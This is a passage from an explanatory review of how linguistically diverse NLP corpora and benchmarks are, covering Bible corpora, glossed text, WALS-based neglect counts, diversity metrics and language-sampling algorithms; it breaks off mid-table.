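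*The taggedPBC* compares its tags with the output of an existing tagger for 31 languages. On average, the two agree on 84% of nouns and pronouns and 77% of verbs and auxiliaries. But 25 of the 31 languages are Indo-European and none is Atlantic-Congo, so the test has the same skew that the corpus was meant to avoid. Projection also seems to work best for languages similar to English. Agreement on verbs averages 88% for the seven Germanic languages and 71% for the six that are not Indo-European. It is lowest for Irish, at 46%.

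A second test used hand-annotated treebanks in 86 languages. On average, 137 nouns and 89 verbs had the same form and tag in both corpora. This shows that many tags are right, but how many are wrong is unclear without a count of the mismatches.

The best evidence for the tags comes from word order. The author divided the number of verses in which a noun or pronoun came before the verb by the number in which the verb came first. This ratio clearly separated subject–verb from verb–subject languages, as classified by WALS (646 languages) and Grambank (937). The author then used the ratio in a simple classifier to assign an order to 790 languages that the databases had not classified. The author checked ten of these on which this classifier and another had disagreed, and published descriptions confirmed the first classifier's answer for all ten. Even patchy tags can apparently answer coarse questions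 about grammar, which could help fill gaps in the typological databases.

### Interlinear glossed text

Linguists who document a language have their own form of annotation. In interlinear glossed text, each sentence comes with a gloss, which gives the meaning or grammatical function of each part of each word, and usually with a translation. Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), in *GlossLM*, give an example from Arapaho, an Algic language of the western United States:

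| Sentence | nuhu' | tih-'eeneti-3i' | heneenei3oobei-3i' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | this | when.PAST-speak-3PL | IC.tell.the.truth-3PL |

The translation is "When they speak, they tell the truth." Hyphens separate the parts of a word. The ending *-3i'* means "they", so its gloss is 3PL, for third person plural. The 3 in *-3i'* is a letter pronounced like the "th" in "think". IC stands for initial change, an alteration to the start of a verb.

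Glosses contain much more grammatical information than part-of-speech tags, and they come from people who have studied the language. Grammars and research papers contain many glossed sentences. Ginn and colleagues collected about 250,000 distinct ones, in roughly 1,800 languages from more than 150 families.

Most languages in the corpus, however, have very few examples. Half have fewer than ten, while Arapaho alone has about a fifth of the data. Linguists also label grammar inconsistently. The corpus has 11,493 distinct grammatical labels, and S can mean "singular", "subject" or "noun" depending on who wrote the gloss. Authors often choose sentences to illustrate a point of grammar, so the sentences are not a random sample of speech.

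### How close is GlossLM to the average language?

Ginn and colleagues also compared their corpus with Grambank. They represented each language as a list of 161 feature values, mostly ones and zeros. They then averaged these lists over the corpus, weighted by each language's number of examples, and compared the result with the average over all Grambank languages.

They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The corpus scored 0.92, and the single language in it closest to the Grambank average scored 0.81.

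This makes the corpus look more representative than it may be, because averaging several languages tends to raise their similarity to the world average. If every feature were present in half of the world's languages, the world average would be 0.5 for each feature, and a random language, whose values are all 0 or 1, would have a similarity of about 0.71 to that average. For the average of *k* random languages, the expected similarity is about √(*k*/(*k* + 1)), or 0.91 for five languages and 0.93 for six. Real features are less evenly split, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a score of 0.92 is about what a handful of randomly chosen languages would get, and lower than we would expect from 1,800.

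The data behind the score is also incomplete. Only 43% of the corpus's languages are in Grambank, although these supply 72% of the examples. An algorithm estimated 9.7% of the feature values, and the comparison left out features with too many missing values.

Averages also don't show which features occur together in the same language. If half the languages in a corpus put the verb last and half have prepositions, the averages are the same whether or not any language does both. A parser that wasn't trained on that combination may handle it badly.

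Ginn and colleagues list the five features that their corpus under-represents most. Three are word orders in which a numeral, an adjective or a demonstrative such as "this" follows the noun. Swahili has all three orders, as in *vitabu vitatu*, "three books" (literally "books three"). The other two features are serial verbs and a consistent subject–verb order.

The corpus is still useful for transfer. Ginn and colleagues trained a glossing model on it, then tested the model on four languages it had not seen. With no examples in those languages, it got about 2% of word parts right. After further training on 705 examples of Lezgi, a language of the Caucasus, it got 57% right, while the same kind of model without the multilingual glosses got 42%. For Nyangbo, a language of Ghana with 2,100 training examples, the multilingual glosses did not help.

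### One book per language

Bible corpora have more text per language than GlossLM. According to *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023), the Parallel Bible Corpus has over 30,000 verses for 141 languages and about 7,900, the length of a New Testament, for 1,038 others. An English New Testament has about 180,000 words, which is more than many treebanks have but very little for pretraining.

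*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages and compares its quality in each language with the amount of parallel text available. Quality changed noticeably at about 40,000 passages, mostly single sentences, an amount the paper describes as a Bible plus at least one other source. A language with only a New Testament has far less.

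Bible text also covers few topics, and Alastruey and colleagues note that its language is often very old and formal. They consider this acceptable for a model that only has to understand a language, but expect a model that writes in this style to sound unnatural and make mistakes. Because every Bible is a translation, its sentences may follow the structure of the source text more closely than a speaker's own sentences would.

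Bible translations can also spell words differently from other texts in the same language. The Parallel Bible Corpus's translation into Huichol, a language of Mexico, uses a different spelling from most current studies of the language, so a model trained on it might not recognise the same words in other texts. The Urdu Bible marks vowels that the Urdu treebank leaves out. After conversion to Latin letters, the two shared only one verb form.

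For many languages, however, there is no text to test on except the Bible, so Taxi1500, which tests how well models sort sentences by topic, uses Bible verses. Alastruey and colleagues test on the Gospel of John, which they keep out of their training data. They report useful translation from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, but their own test set of other kinds of text covers only 275. For most of the rest, the scores measure only how well the system translates scripture. Even for that they may be too high, because the system's base model could have been trained on the same verses from the web.

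### Results on ordinary text

Models trained only on religious text do badly on other kinds of text. Rowe and colleagues trained Kiriol translation models on about 36,000 passages from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine, then tested them on dictionary examples such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack". The average score was 4.23 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Translations that score this low are usually unusable.

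Adding just 300 to 600 dictionary sentences to the training data raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points, but a native speaker who rated a small sample of the translations found hardly any difference. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the improvement to show. The added sentences came from the same dictionary as the test sentences, so some of the gain may come from learning the dictionary's style.

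*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) similarly reports that models trained only on religious text did much worse on news than on religious text, although the drop was smaller for languages with more training data. Pretrained models given 2,500 pairs of news sentences did better than models trained from scratch on news and a larger amount of religious text. Pretraining must account for part of that advantage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the news sentences.

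A translation model trained on one part of the Bible can do much worse on another. Setiawan and colleagues trained a model on the New Testament in Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers, and tested it on Genesis. Its score on a version of BLEU fell from 25.19 on held-out New Testament verses to 7.66 on Genesis. In the English source text, 25.9% of the words in the Genesis passages did not occur in the training data, compared with 8.1% for the held-out New Testament verses.

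Setiawan and colleagues recovered much of the loss by asking a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to correct the first model's draft using similar sentences and a word list. The score rose to 19.88. Gemini scored only 2.98 when it translated with no draft or examples. Most of the useful example sentences came from the New Testament itself. A better method can therefore produce considerably better translations from the same text, but Genesis is still scripture, and conversation or news would presumably be harder to translate.

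Mixed training data has given better results. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes a system trained on Bible verses and professional translations of general text. Kokborok is a Sino-Tibetan language of northeast India. The system scored 38.56 BLEU on general sentences and 28.03 on the Bible when translating into English. NLLB, Meta's earlier 200-language model, had no Kokborok training and scored 0.63 on the same general sentences. The new system did much worse from English into Kokborok, scoring 15.25. The general test sentences came from the same collection as some of the training data, so the system would probably do worse on everyday text from other sources.

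## Grammatical features missing from well-resourced languages

A corpus can include many language families and still lack whole types of grammar, because a language's family is only a rough guide to its structure. Two papers therefore compare language resources directly with the feature values in WALS. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy et al., 2020) counts the values that no well-resourced language has. *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity* (Samardžić, Gutierrez et al., 2024) measures how closely the grammar of the languages in a dataset matches that of a diverse sample.

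### Six classes of language

Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages by two counts. One was the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. The other was the number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of unlabelled text. They arrived at six classes:

| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
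| 0 | Virtually none | Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Navajo, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | As much text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

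Classes 0 to 2 contain 98% of the languages and a little under a third of the speakers.

The classes are now dated, and the two catalogues never held much data for low-resource languages. *Shoulders of Giants* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer version of the classes that also counts datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Of the 6,419 languages it covers, 6,135 are in class 0. The median class 0 language has no datasets on Hugging Face, compared with 657 for the median class 5 language.

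The 2020 classes still predict how accurately a language model answers questions about a language's grammar. Arčon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the WALS features of the 100 languages in the atlas's core sample. Its accuracy rose with class (rank correlation 0.73) and ranged from 70% for Hebrew to 25% for Maricopa, a language of Arizona.

### Feature values that only poorly resourced languages have

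WALS had 1,139 feature values when Joshi and colleagues did their count. They found that 549 of these (48%) occur in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5. That is an average of 2.9 neglected values per feature, but the number varies greatly between features. These are the four most and four least neglected:

| Feature | Neglected values |
|---|---|
| 144E Multiple negative constructions in SVO languages | 23 |
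| 144M Multiple negative constructions in SOV languages | 23 |
| 144F Obligatory double negation in SVO languages | 22 |
| 144O Optional double negation in SOV languages | 21 |
| 83A Order of object and verb | 0 |
| 82A Order of subject and verb | 0 |
| 97A Order of object and verb, combined with that of adjective and noun | 0 |
| 86A Order of possessor and noun | 0 |

Feature 144F covers SVO languages in which a negative sentence needs two negative markers, and its values record where the markers go. In Abun, a language of Indonesian Papua, *yo* comes before the verb and *nde* comes at the end of the sentence, as in *Ye yo syo sugum nai ji nde* ("They did not give money to me").

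The four most neglected features all come from one chapter of WALS, Dryer's *Position of Negative Morpheme With Respect to Subject, Object, and Verb*. The chapter divides its topic into 25 features, 13% of all those in the atlas, and many of their values are extremely specific. For feature 144F, WALS sorts 56 languages into 23 values, and 16 of those values, including Breton's, have only one language each.

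Some of these values are not distinct types of grammar. Five of the 28 values of 144E exist only because Dryer lacked information on where the negative word stands relative to the subject or object. Others repeat the same fact. For example, Masakin, a language of Sudan, changes its word order in negative sentences, which gives it a value of its own on two maps. Such values make the neglect look worse than it is, although leaving out the four most neglected features lowers the overall share only from 48% to about 44%.

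### Would a random choice of languages do better?

Classes 3 to 5 contain only 53 languages, about 2% of the total. If 53 languages were well-resourced purely by chance, a value that only one language has would still be neglected 98% of the time. The number of languages with each value therefore gives a rough estimate of how much neglect to expect without any skew:

| Feature | Values | Neglected values expected by chance | Neglected values found |
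|---|---|---|---|
| 144E | 28 | 27 | 23 |
| 144F | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| 144O | 21 | 20 | 21 |

So the well-resourced languages cover these features about as well as 53 randomly chosen languages would. The values are neglected because so few languages have good resources, and the similarity among those languages adds little or nothing to the neglect.

Feature values that occur in many languages would be a better test of skew. A random choice of 53 languages would miss a value found in 100 languages only about 12% of the time, so if many such values were neglected, that would be hard to explain by chance. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many of the 549 neglected values are common.

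### Other problems with the count

A value counts as covered if even one well-resourced language has it, so this measure understates the neglect. Among the 53 languages, only Dutch and German have their value of 144E, so a system's exposure to that pattern depends entirely on those two. Some of the 53 are also not very well resourced. Cebuano, an Austronesian language of the Philippines, is in class 3 largely because of its enormous Wikipedia, most of which a bot wrote.

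The count also ignores frequency. Japanese and English between them cover both orders of object and verb, so feature 83A would have no neglected values even if the data were severely skewed towards verb–object languages. A neglected value also counts the same whether one language has it or several hundred do.

Missing data can raise the count of neglected values, because a value that a well-resourced language has may count as neglected if nobody has recorded it. It can also lower the count, because a rare pattern in a poorly resourced language is left out if nobody has described it. Decisions about what to record also affect the count. Dryer classifies French by colloquial speech, where the *ne* of *ne … pas* is optional. Standard written French requires both words, so using it would probably have removed one value of 144F from the neglected list. Most French training text is presumably closer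 to the written standard.

Some of the features concern sound, such as the number of consonants a language has. These matter for speech recognition but hardly at all for text-only systems. WALS has 20 phonology features, with roughly 100 values between them. Excluding them would put the overall share of neglected values between 43% (if all the phonology values are neglected) and 53% (if none are).

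There seems to be no published recount with current data. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) reports that only 24% of Grambank's values are undefined, so using Grambank would reduce the problem of missing data. But its questions are yes-or-no, and a set of 53 languages would probably include both answers to nearly all of them. A recount could therefore find far fewer missing features because Grambank's categories are broader, without any improvement in the data.

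### Do neglected values cause errors?

Joshi and colleagues suggest that neglected values make transfer harder, and support this with results from *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018). Artetxe and Schwenk trained a model on translated sentences in 93 languages to represent sentences with the same meaning by similar lists of numbers. They tested it by having a program pick the closest match for each English sentence among up to 1,000 sentences in another language. The error rate is the share of wrong picks.

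The first four languages below are Joshi and colleagues' examples. The other three, included for comparison, are in classes 3 to 5 and so have no neglected values by definition.

| Language | Class | Neglected values | Training sentences | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | 1 | 7 | 29,000 | 83.5% |
| Amharic | 2 | 9 | 88,000 | 60.7% |
| Swahili | 2 | 8 | 173,000 | 45.6% |
| Kabyle | 1 | 8 | 15,000 | 39.1% |
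| Cebuano | 3 | 0 | 0 | 81.7% |
| Afrikaans | 3 | 0 | 67,000 | 11.2% |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 | 8,200,000 | 8.3% |

Joshi and colleagues contrast Amharic with Arabic because both are Semitic, but the model had about 93 times as much training data for Arabic, which could easily account for the difference. Cebuano has no neglected values, but its error rate is very high because the model had no Cebuano training data. Among the four original examples, Breton has the fewest neglected values and the most errors.

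The amount of data does not fully explain the error rates either. Afrikaans had less than Amharic, and Marathi, an Indo-European language of India, had an error rate of only 9% with 31,000 sentences, about as many as Breton had. Artetxe and Schwenk think that Marathi benefits from related languages in the training data, whereas Amharic has its own script and benefits little from related languages. Afrikaans is close to Dutch, and Kabyle was helped by another 62,000 sentences in Berber. Artetxe and Schwenk had no explanation for the poor results in Breton. Its unusual negation might contribute, but could hardly account for errors on more than four-fifths of the sentences.

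These error rates are only roughly comparable because the sentences differ between languages. A convincing test would compare many languages that have similar amounts of training data and benefit similarly from related languages.

### The min-max Jaccard score

Samardžić and colleagues avoid one weakness of Joshi and colleagues' method by counting how many languages in a dataset have each feature, not just whether any does. They compare these counts with those for a reference sample, in four steps:

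1. Count the languages with each feature in the dataset and in the reference.
2. If one set has fewer languages, multiply its counts so that both sets have the same total number of languages.
3. For each feature, note the smaller and the larger of the two counts.
4. Add up the smaller counts, add up the larger ones, and divide the first sum by the second.

If *a* and *b* are the two counts for a feature, the score is Σ min(*a*, *b*) / Σ max(*a*, *b*). It is 1 if all the counts match and 0 if the two sets have no features in common.

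Suppose a dataset has five languages and the reference has ten, so we double the dataset's counts:

| Feature | Dataset | Doubled | Reference | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object before verb | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Prepositions | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Adjective before noun | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 17 |

The score is 11/17, or 0.65. The dataset has too few object–verb languages and too many with prepositions. Replacing one verb–object language that has prepositions with an object–verb language that has postpositions would raise the score to 13/15, or 0.87. The method's main advantage is that it identifies which languages to add. But like the comparison of GlossLM with Grambank, it does not measure which features occur together in the same language.

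The reference is the 100-language core sample in WALS. By Arčon and colleagues' count, 28 of its languages are from Eurasia, 31 from the Americas, 17 from Africa, 17 from Papua and Oceania and seven from Australia. The Americas have a larger share of the sample than of the world's languages, and Africa has a smaller one, so a dataset that matched the world's proportions would score below 1. Such a score therefore does not necessarily mean that a dataset is skewed. For comparisons that need text, Samardžić and colleagues use TeDDi, a collection of texts in 89 languages, most of them from the core sample.

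### Scores for well-known datasets

For sentence structure, Samardžić and colleagues used 103 yes-or-no features from lang2vec. Roughly 40% of the values are estimates based on the closest languages. The scores were as follows:

| Dataset | Contents | Languages | Families | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible 100 | Bible translations | 103 | 30 | 0.811 |
| XTREME | Benchmark with several tasks | 40 | 14 | 0.775 |
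| TyDiQA | Question answering | 11 | 10 | 0.751 |
| XCOPA | Reasoning about cause and effect | 11 | 11 | 0.737 |
| Universal Dependencies | Treebanks | 106 | 20 | 0.736 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 15 | 7 | 0.711 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia text for pretraining a model | 97 | 15 | 0.710 |
| XQuAD | Question answering | 12 | 6 | 0.680 |
| XGLUE | Benchmark with several tasks | 19 | 7 | 0.674 |

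An earlier measure based on entropy ranks the datasets similarly, with the Bible corpus again more representative than Universal Dependencies. Adding languages does not guarantee a better score. mBERT has 97 languages, chosen mainly for the size of their Wikipedias, and scores lower than XCOPA, which has 11.

The comparison unfairly favors the large datasets because, as with GlossLM, larger sets of languages score higher even when chosen at random. If each feature were present in between a quarter and a half of the reference languages, a random set of 11 languages would score about 0.65 to 0.78, and a random set of 100 about 0.87 to 0.92. TyDiQA and XCOPA are within the range for their size. Universal Dependencies and mBERT are well below theirs, so their choice of languages is clearly skewed. Even the Bible corpus scores somewhat lower than a random set of its size would.

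### Word length as a measure of word structure

The features in lang2vec do not include morphology, the structure of words. Samardžić and colleagues therefore used average word length as a substitute, since languages that combine many meaningful parts in a word tend to have longer words. Chukchi, a language of northeastern Siberia, is an extreme case. Its word *təmeyŋəlevtpəγtərkən* means "I have a fierce headache" and contains parts meaning "great", "head" and "hurt". Chukchi words average 8.5 characters in TeDDi, compared with 4.2 for English and 3.2 for Vietnamese.

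The method requires only a short text. Samardžić and colleagues took up to 10,000 words per language, calculated the average word length, and grouped the languages into bands one character wide. They then compared the number of languages in each band with the number in TeDDi. Samples of 500 words gave almost the same ranking of languages.

Languages with very long words are the most obvious gap. XTREME, XGLUE, TyDiQA and mBERT include no languages whose words average more than eight characters, while Universal Dependencies and XCOPA include some. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman et al., 2024) found that XTREME-R, a successor to XTREME, includes no strongly prefixing languages.

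Filling the gap would be difficult. Samardžić and colleagues name 12 languages in TeDDi whose words average over seven characters, and ten of these, including Plains Cree and Wichita, are extinct, endangered or vulnerable. Only Zulu and Luvale, both Bantu languages, are safe.

Word length is a fairly rough guide to morphology. It correlated at 0.69 with a complexity score that Samardžić and colleagues calculated from 26 WALS features. Turkish scored highest of the languages they compared, but its words average only 6.1 characters.

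Spelling conventions also affect the result. Zulu writes "I love you" as one word, *ngiyakuthanda*, while the related Northern Sotho writes it as four, *ke a go rata*. Chinese words look short because one character stands for a whole syllable. *Wǒmen*, "we", has five letters in the Latin alphabet but two Chinese characters. Samardžić and colleagues kept the original scripts for their main results, because language systems have to process text as people write it, but they also adjusted the lengths for Chinese, Japanese and Korean:

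| Dataset | Original scripts | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies | 0.650 | 0.665 |
| XCOPA | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| mBERT | 0.603 | 0.617 |
| XNLI | 0.598 | 0.704 |
| XQuAD | 0.588 | 0.634 |
| Bible 100 | 0.534 | 0.617 |
| TyDiQA | 0.525 | 0.552 |
| XGLUE | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| XTREME | 0.457 | 0.471 |

The adjustment moves XNLI from fourth place to first, although XNLI contains only one of the three languages, Chinese. With so few languages, a small change in method can affect the ranking more than real differences between datasets do.

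Ploeger and colleagues object that average word length may also vary between kinds of text in the same language, since legal documents probably have longer words than film subtitles. This matters because TeDDi mixes subtitles, Bible translations, books and examples from grammars, while mBERT's training data consists of encyclopedia articles. The averages for German, Greek, Russian, Georgian and Lavukaleve (Solomon Islands) are all between 4.7 and 4.9 characters, so text with words 0.3 characters longer would move all five into the next band. Samardžić and colleagues found that the averages were stable across sample sizes, but their short and long samples came from the same collection of texts, so this finding does not rule out variation between kinds of text.

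## Research papers that call their languages typologically diverse

NLP researchers cannot test a system on thousands of languages, so many test it on ten or so and describe these as typologically diverse. The phrase implies that the results would hold for many other languages. Ploeger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how researchers use this phrase, and whether the languages they apply it to really differ in grammar. Their objection to word length as a measure was a side issue.

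### An audit of 110 papers

Ploeger and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 153,309 papers published up to 2023. About 92,000 came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, and the rest from five large AI conferences. They looked for "typolog" and "div" in either order, which caught both "typologically diverse languages" and "languages of diverse typologies". The search returned 194 papers, all but six from the Anthology.

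Two of the researchers then read these papers and recorded whether each one described a particular set of languages as typologically diverse, whether it introduced a dataset, and which languages it used. They did not count papers that only repeated someone else's description, or the phrase "typologically different", since even Dutch and German differ in some ways.

One study found 110 papers that claim their languages are typologically diverse, 38 of which introduced a dataset. Those 38 probably matter most, because later researchers reuse the datasets and often repeat the description.

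The two readers agreed fairly well on what counted as a claim, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.44 for the lists of languages, partly because the readers sometimes used different codes for the same language, such as "ger" and "deu" for German. They settled the differences by discussion. The total of 110 is certainly too low for the whole field, because some authors make the claim only in the body of a paper.

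### Which languages the papers used

Four of the 110 papers did not specify which languages they used. The other 106 used between 2 and 90 languages, with a median of 11, and half of them used between 8 and 18.

English was the most common language, with 63 papers, followed by German (60), Russian (58) and Finnish (57). No language of the Americas appeared in more than 10 papers, although the Americas have about 15% of the world's languages. The papers used 315 languages between them, but 160 of these appeared in only one paper.

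Newer work has a similar imbalance. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 51 multilingual benchmarks that together include 219 languages, 38% of them Indo-European.

### The reasons they gave

Many of the papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted families, as in a search dataset with 18 languages "from 10 language families and 13 sub-families". Others mentioned a few grammatical features or cited the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS). One of the more systematic teams, which built a corpus of child language, used a program to group languages by their recorded features and then chose from the groups that differed most.

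In most of the justifications, the researchers described how diverse the languages they had already chosen were, but not whether diversity had played any part in the choice.

The least diverse set in the audit was English, French and Spanish. *An Unsupervised, Geometric and Syntax-aware Quantification of Polysemy* (Goel, Sharma and Kumaraguru, 2022) used them to test a measure of how many senses a word has. Goel's thesis describes them as "three typologically diverse languages". All three are Indo-European, normally put the verb between subject and object, and have prepositions and articles. They may have been a sensible choice for a first test, but we can learn little from them about languages with other kinds of grammar.

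*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) uses the heading "Maximal Diversity" for four languages, one each from Germanic, Romance, Sinitic and Semitic. It calls these four separate families, although Germanic and Romance are both branches of Indo-European. Part of its evidence is that no two of the languages have the same values on all four WALS properties it considers. This is a weak test, because two languages could match on three and still pass. The paper also reports large lang2vec typological distances between the languages, which are better evidence.

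### Mean pairwise distance

Ploeger and colleagues measured the diversity of each paper's languages in two ways, and added two more in later work. The simplest is mean pairwise distance, the average typological distance between two languages in the set. For a set *L* of *n* languages, it is

MPD(*L*) = Σ dist(*i*, *j*) / *n*(*n* − 1),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different languages.

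The audit used the syntactic distances in lang2vec. Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. If Norwegian is as far from Spanish as Danish is, the average distance between the three languages is (0.22 + 0.59 + 0.59) / 3, or 0.47.

Spanish is nearly as far from Danish as Japanese is, so we should not expect large differences between sets. Across the audited papers, the average distance within a set had a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest average was for another set of only three languages: North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. None of these normally puts the verb first, so a set can have a very high average distance and still leave out a common word order.

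The scores also depend on the software. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, report 0.079 for Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German, and 0.375 for Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba. The second set scores higher, as expected, but its score is still well below the audit's distance between Danish and Spanish. Scores from different tools are therefore not comparable, even when both tools use lang2vec.

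### Feature value inclusion and entropy

Feature value inclusion is the share of possible feature values that occur somewhere in the set. For each feature, one divides the number of values found by the number that exist, then averages the results over all features:

FVI(*L*) = (1/*F*) Σ (values of *f* found in *L*) / (possible values of *f*),

where *F* is the number of features and the sum covers each feature *f*.

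A yes-or-no feature scores 1 if the set includes both answers and 0.5 if it includes only one. Even a single language with no missing data would score 0.5, so high scores are less impressive than they look. If every feature is yes-or-no and has at least one recorded value, a score of 0.94 means about one feature in eight has only one of its two values.

Inclusion also ignores how many languages have each value. Entropy takes this into account. For a yes-or-no feature, it is

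H(*f*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of languages with the answer "yes". The entropy of the set is the average over all features. For one feature it is 0 if all the languages agree and 1 if they are evenly split.

Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, illustrate the difference with two sets of five languages. These are the second and third rows below, where 1 means that a language has the feature and 0 that it does not:

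| Values in five languages | Inclusion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.97 |

For the second row, *p* is 0.8, so the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72. If the feature is having a definite article, only one language in the second row lacks it, so anything a researcher concludes about languages without a definite article depends on that one language.

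*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from outside NLP that divides diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread among them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. In this framework, inclusion measures variety, mean pairwise distance measures disparity, and entropy combines variety with balance. A set of languages can score well on one part and badly on another, so a single score is not enough to show that it is diverse. Estève and colleagues analysed 188 papers and found about 80 different measures under more than 100 names.

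Like the min-max Jaccard score, inclusion and entropy do not show which features occur together. For example, a set of four languages might vary in two features: whether the object comes before the verb, and whether the language has prepositions. If each language has a different combination, the set scores 1 on both inclusion and entropy. A set of two verb–object languages with prepositions and two object–verb languages without them gets the same scores, although it lacks half of the possible combinations. Mean pairwise distance, however, is lower for the second set (0.94 versus 1.14, before any rescaling).

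Ploeger and colleagues looked for missing combinations by plotting languages on a map that places grammatically similar languages close together. Even in the audited paper with the highest inclusion, the languages crowded some parts of the map and left others nearly empty.

### When more languages stop helping

The audited datasets show how little the number of languages reveals about their diversity:

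| Dataset | Task | Languages | Mean pairwise distance | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHate-999 | Detecting abuse | 6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| TyDiQA | Question answering | 11 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Multi-SimLex | Similarity of word meanings | 12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| MasakhaPOS | Parts of speech in African languages | 20 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MKQA | Question answering | 25 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| MASSIVE | Understanding commands | 51 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

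XHate-999 and MASSIVE have the same average distance, although MASSIVE covers over eight times as many languages and far more feature values. MKQA has more than twice the median number of languages, but its distance is below average. Ploeger and colleagues attribute the low distance partly to MKQA's groups of similar languages, such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

Among the audited papers, inclusion rose with the number of languages up to about 40 and then levelled off. Nearly all sets of 30 or more languages had an average distance between 0.6 and 0.7, so adding languages did not raise the average distance much either. Researchers usually enlarge a set with languages that already have data, and these tend to resemble the languages already in the set.

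The curve flattens because the common values are already in the set and each rare value has little effect on the average, so the flattening does not show that 40 languages are enough. If 1% of languages have a value, a random set of 40 languages would miss it about two times in three.

### Is family a good stand-in for grammar?

Researchers who select languages for diversity usually take them from different families. Ploeger and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to get different grammars. Family membership is binary, so by this measure Dutch is as close to Hindi as it is to German. Families also vary hugely in size, so taking one language from each could mean taking Basque, the only member of its family, and one of over a thousand Atlantic-Congo languages. Two researchers who follow the same rule can therefore end up with very different samples. Creoles are hard to place in any family,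 and some typologists leave them out.

Ploeger and colleagues also tested the idea on Grambank by finding, for each language, the one that shared the most feature values with it. In 32% of cases, this closest match belonged to another family, so two languages from different families can be very similar in grammar.

But family is quite informative. The closest match was a relative 68% of the time, while two languages picked at random from Glottolog are related only about 8% of the time. Isolates also raise the remaining 32%, because they have no relatives to match.

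Ploeger and colleagues report that in most of the 25 largest language families, two languages share less than 60% of their feature values on average. Yet in their random samples of 20 languages from around the world, the average pair shared 66%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that languages in the same family are less alike than languages picked at random. The most likely explanation is that the first calculation included languages with many missing values and counted the gaps as differences.

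### Why typologists sample by family anyway

Typologists have a good reason to sample languages by family, genus and region rather than by grammar. If a linguist wants to know whether object–verb languages tend to have postpositions, choosing languages for their word order and adpositions will partly determine the answer. She can establish a language's family, genus and region without looking at either feature.

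Ploeger and colleagues point out that NLP researchers usually study something other than grammar, such as how accurately a model translates. Choosing languages by their grammar is therefore not circular, because it does not determine the model's accuracy in advance.

This argument seems right for most tests of models, but the circularity returns if the task is to identify grammatical features, as in Arčon and colleagues' WALS quiz. Family can also affect a model's accuracy in ways that have little to do with grammar. Marathi probably did well in Artetxe and Schwenk's experiment because the training data contained related languages, which share vocabulary with it. Several languages in a grammatically diverse sample could benefit from the same well-resourced relative, so their scores would not be independent. It therefore makes sense to check the families in a sample even after choosing it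 by grammar.

### The MaxSum and MaxMin algorithms

Ploeger and colleagues propose two algorithms that choose languages directly by their Grambank values. Both begin in the same way:

1. Convert the six word-order features that have several values into yes-or-no features, which gives about 200 features in all.
2. Remove languages with more than 25% of their values missing, and entries that stand for a group of languages, such as Oceanic.
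3. Calculate the distance between every pair of languages.
4. Start the sample with the language whose distances to all the others have the largest total. This is the most unusual language.
5. Add the language farthest from it.

After that, both algorithms add one language at a time until the sample is large enough. MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen. MaxMin adds the language that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

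Suppose the first two languages are X and Y, with a distance of 1.0 between them, and there are two candidates for third place:

| Candidate | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Total | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
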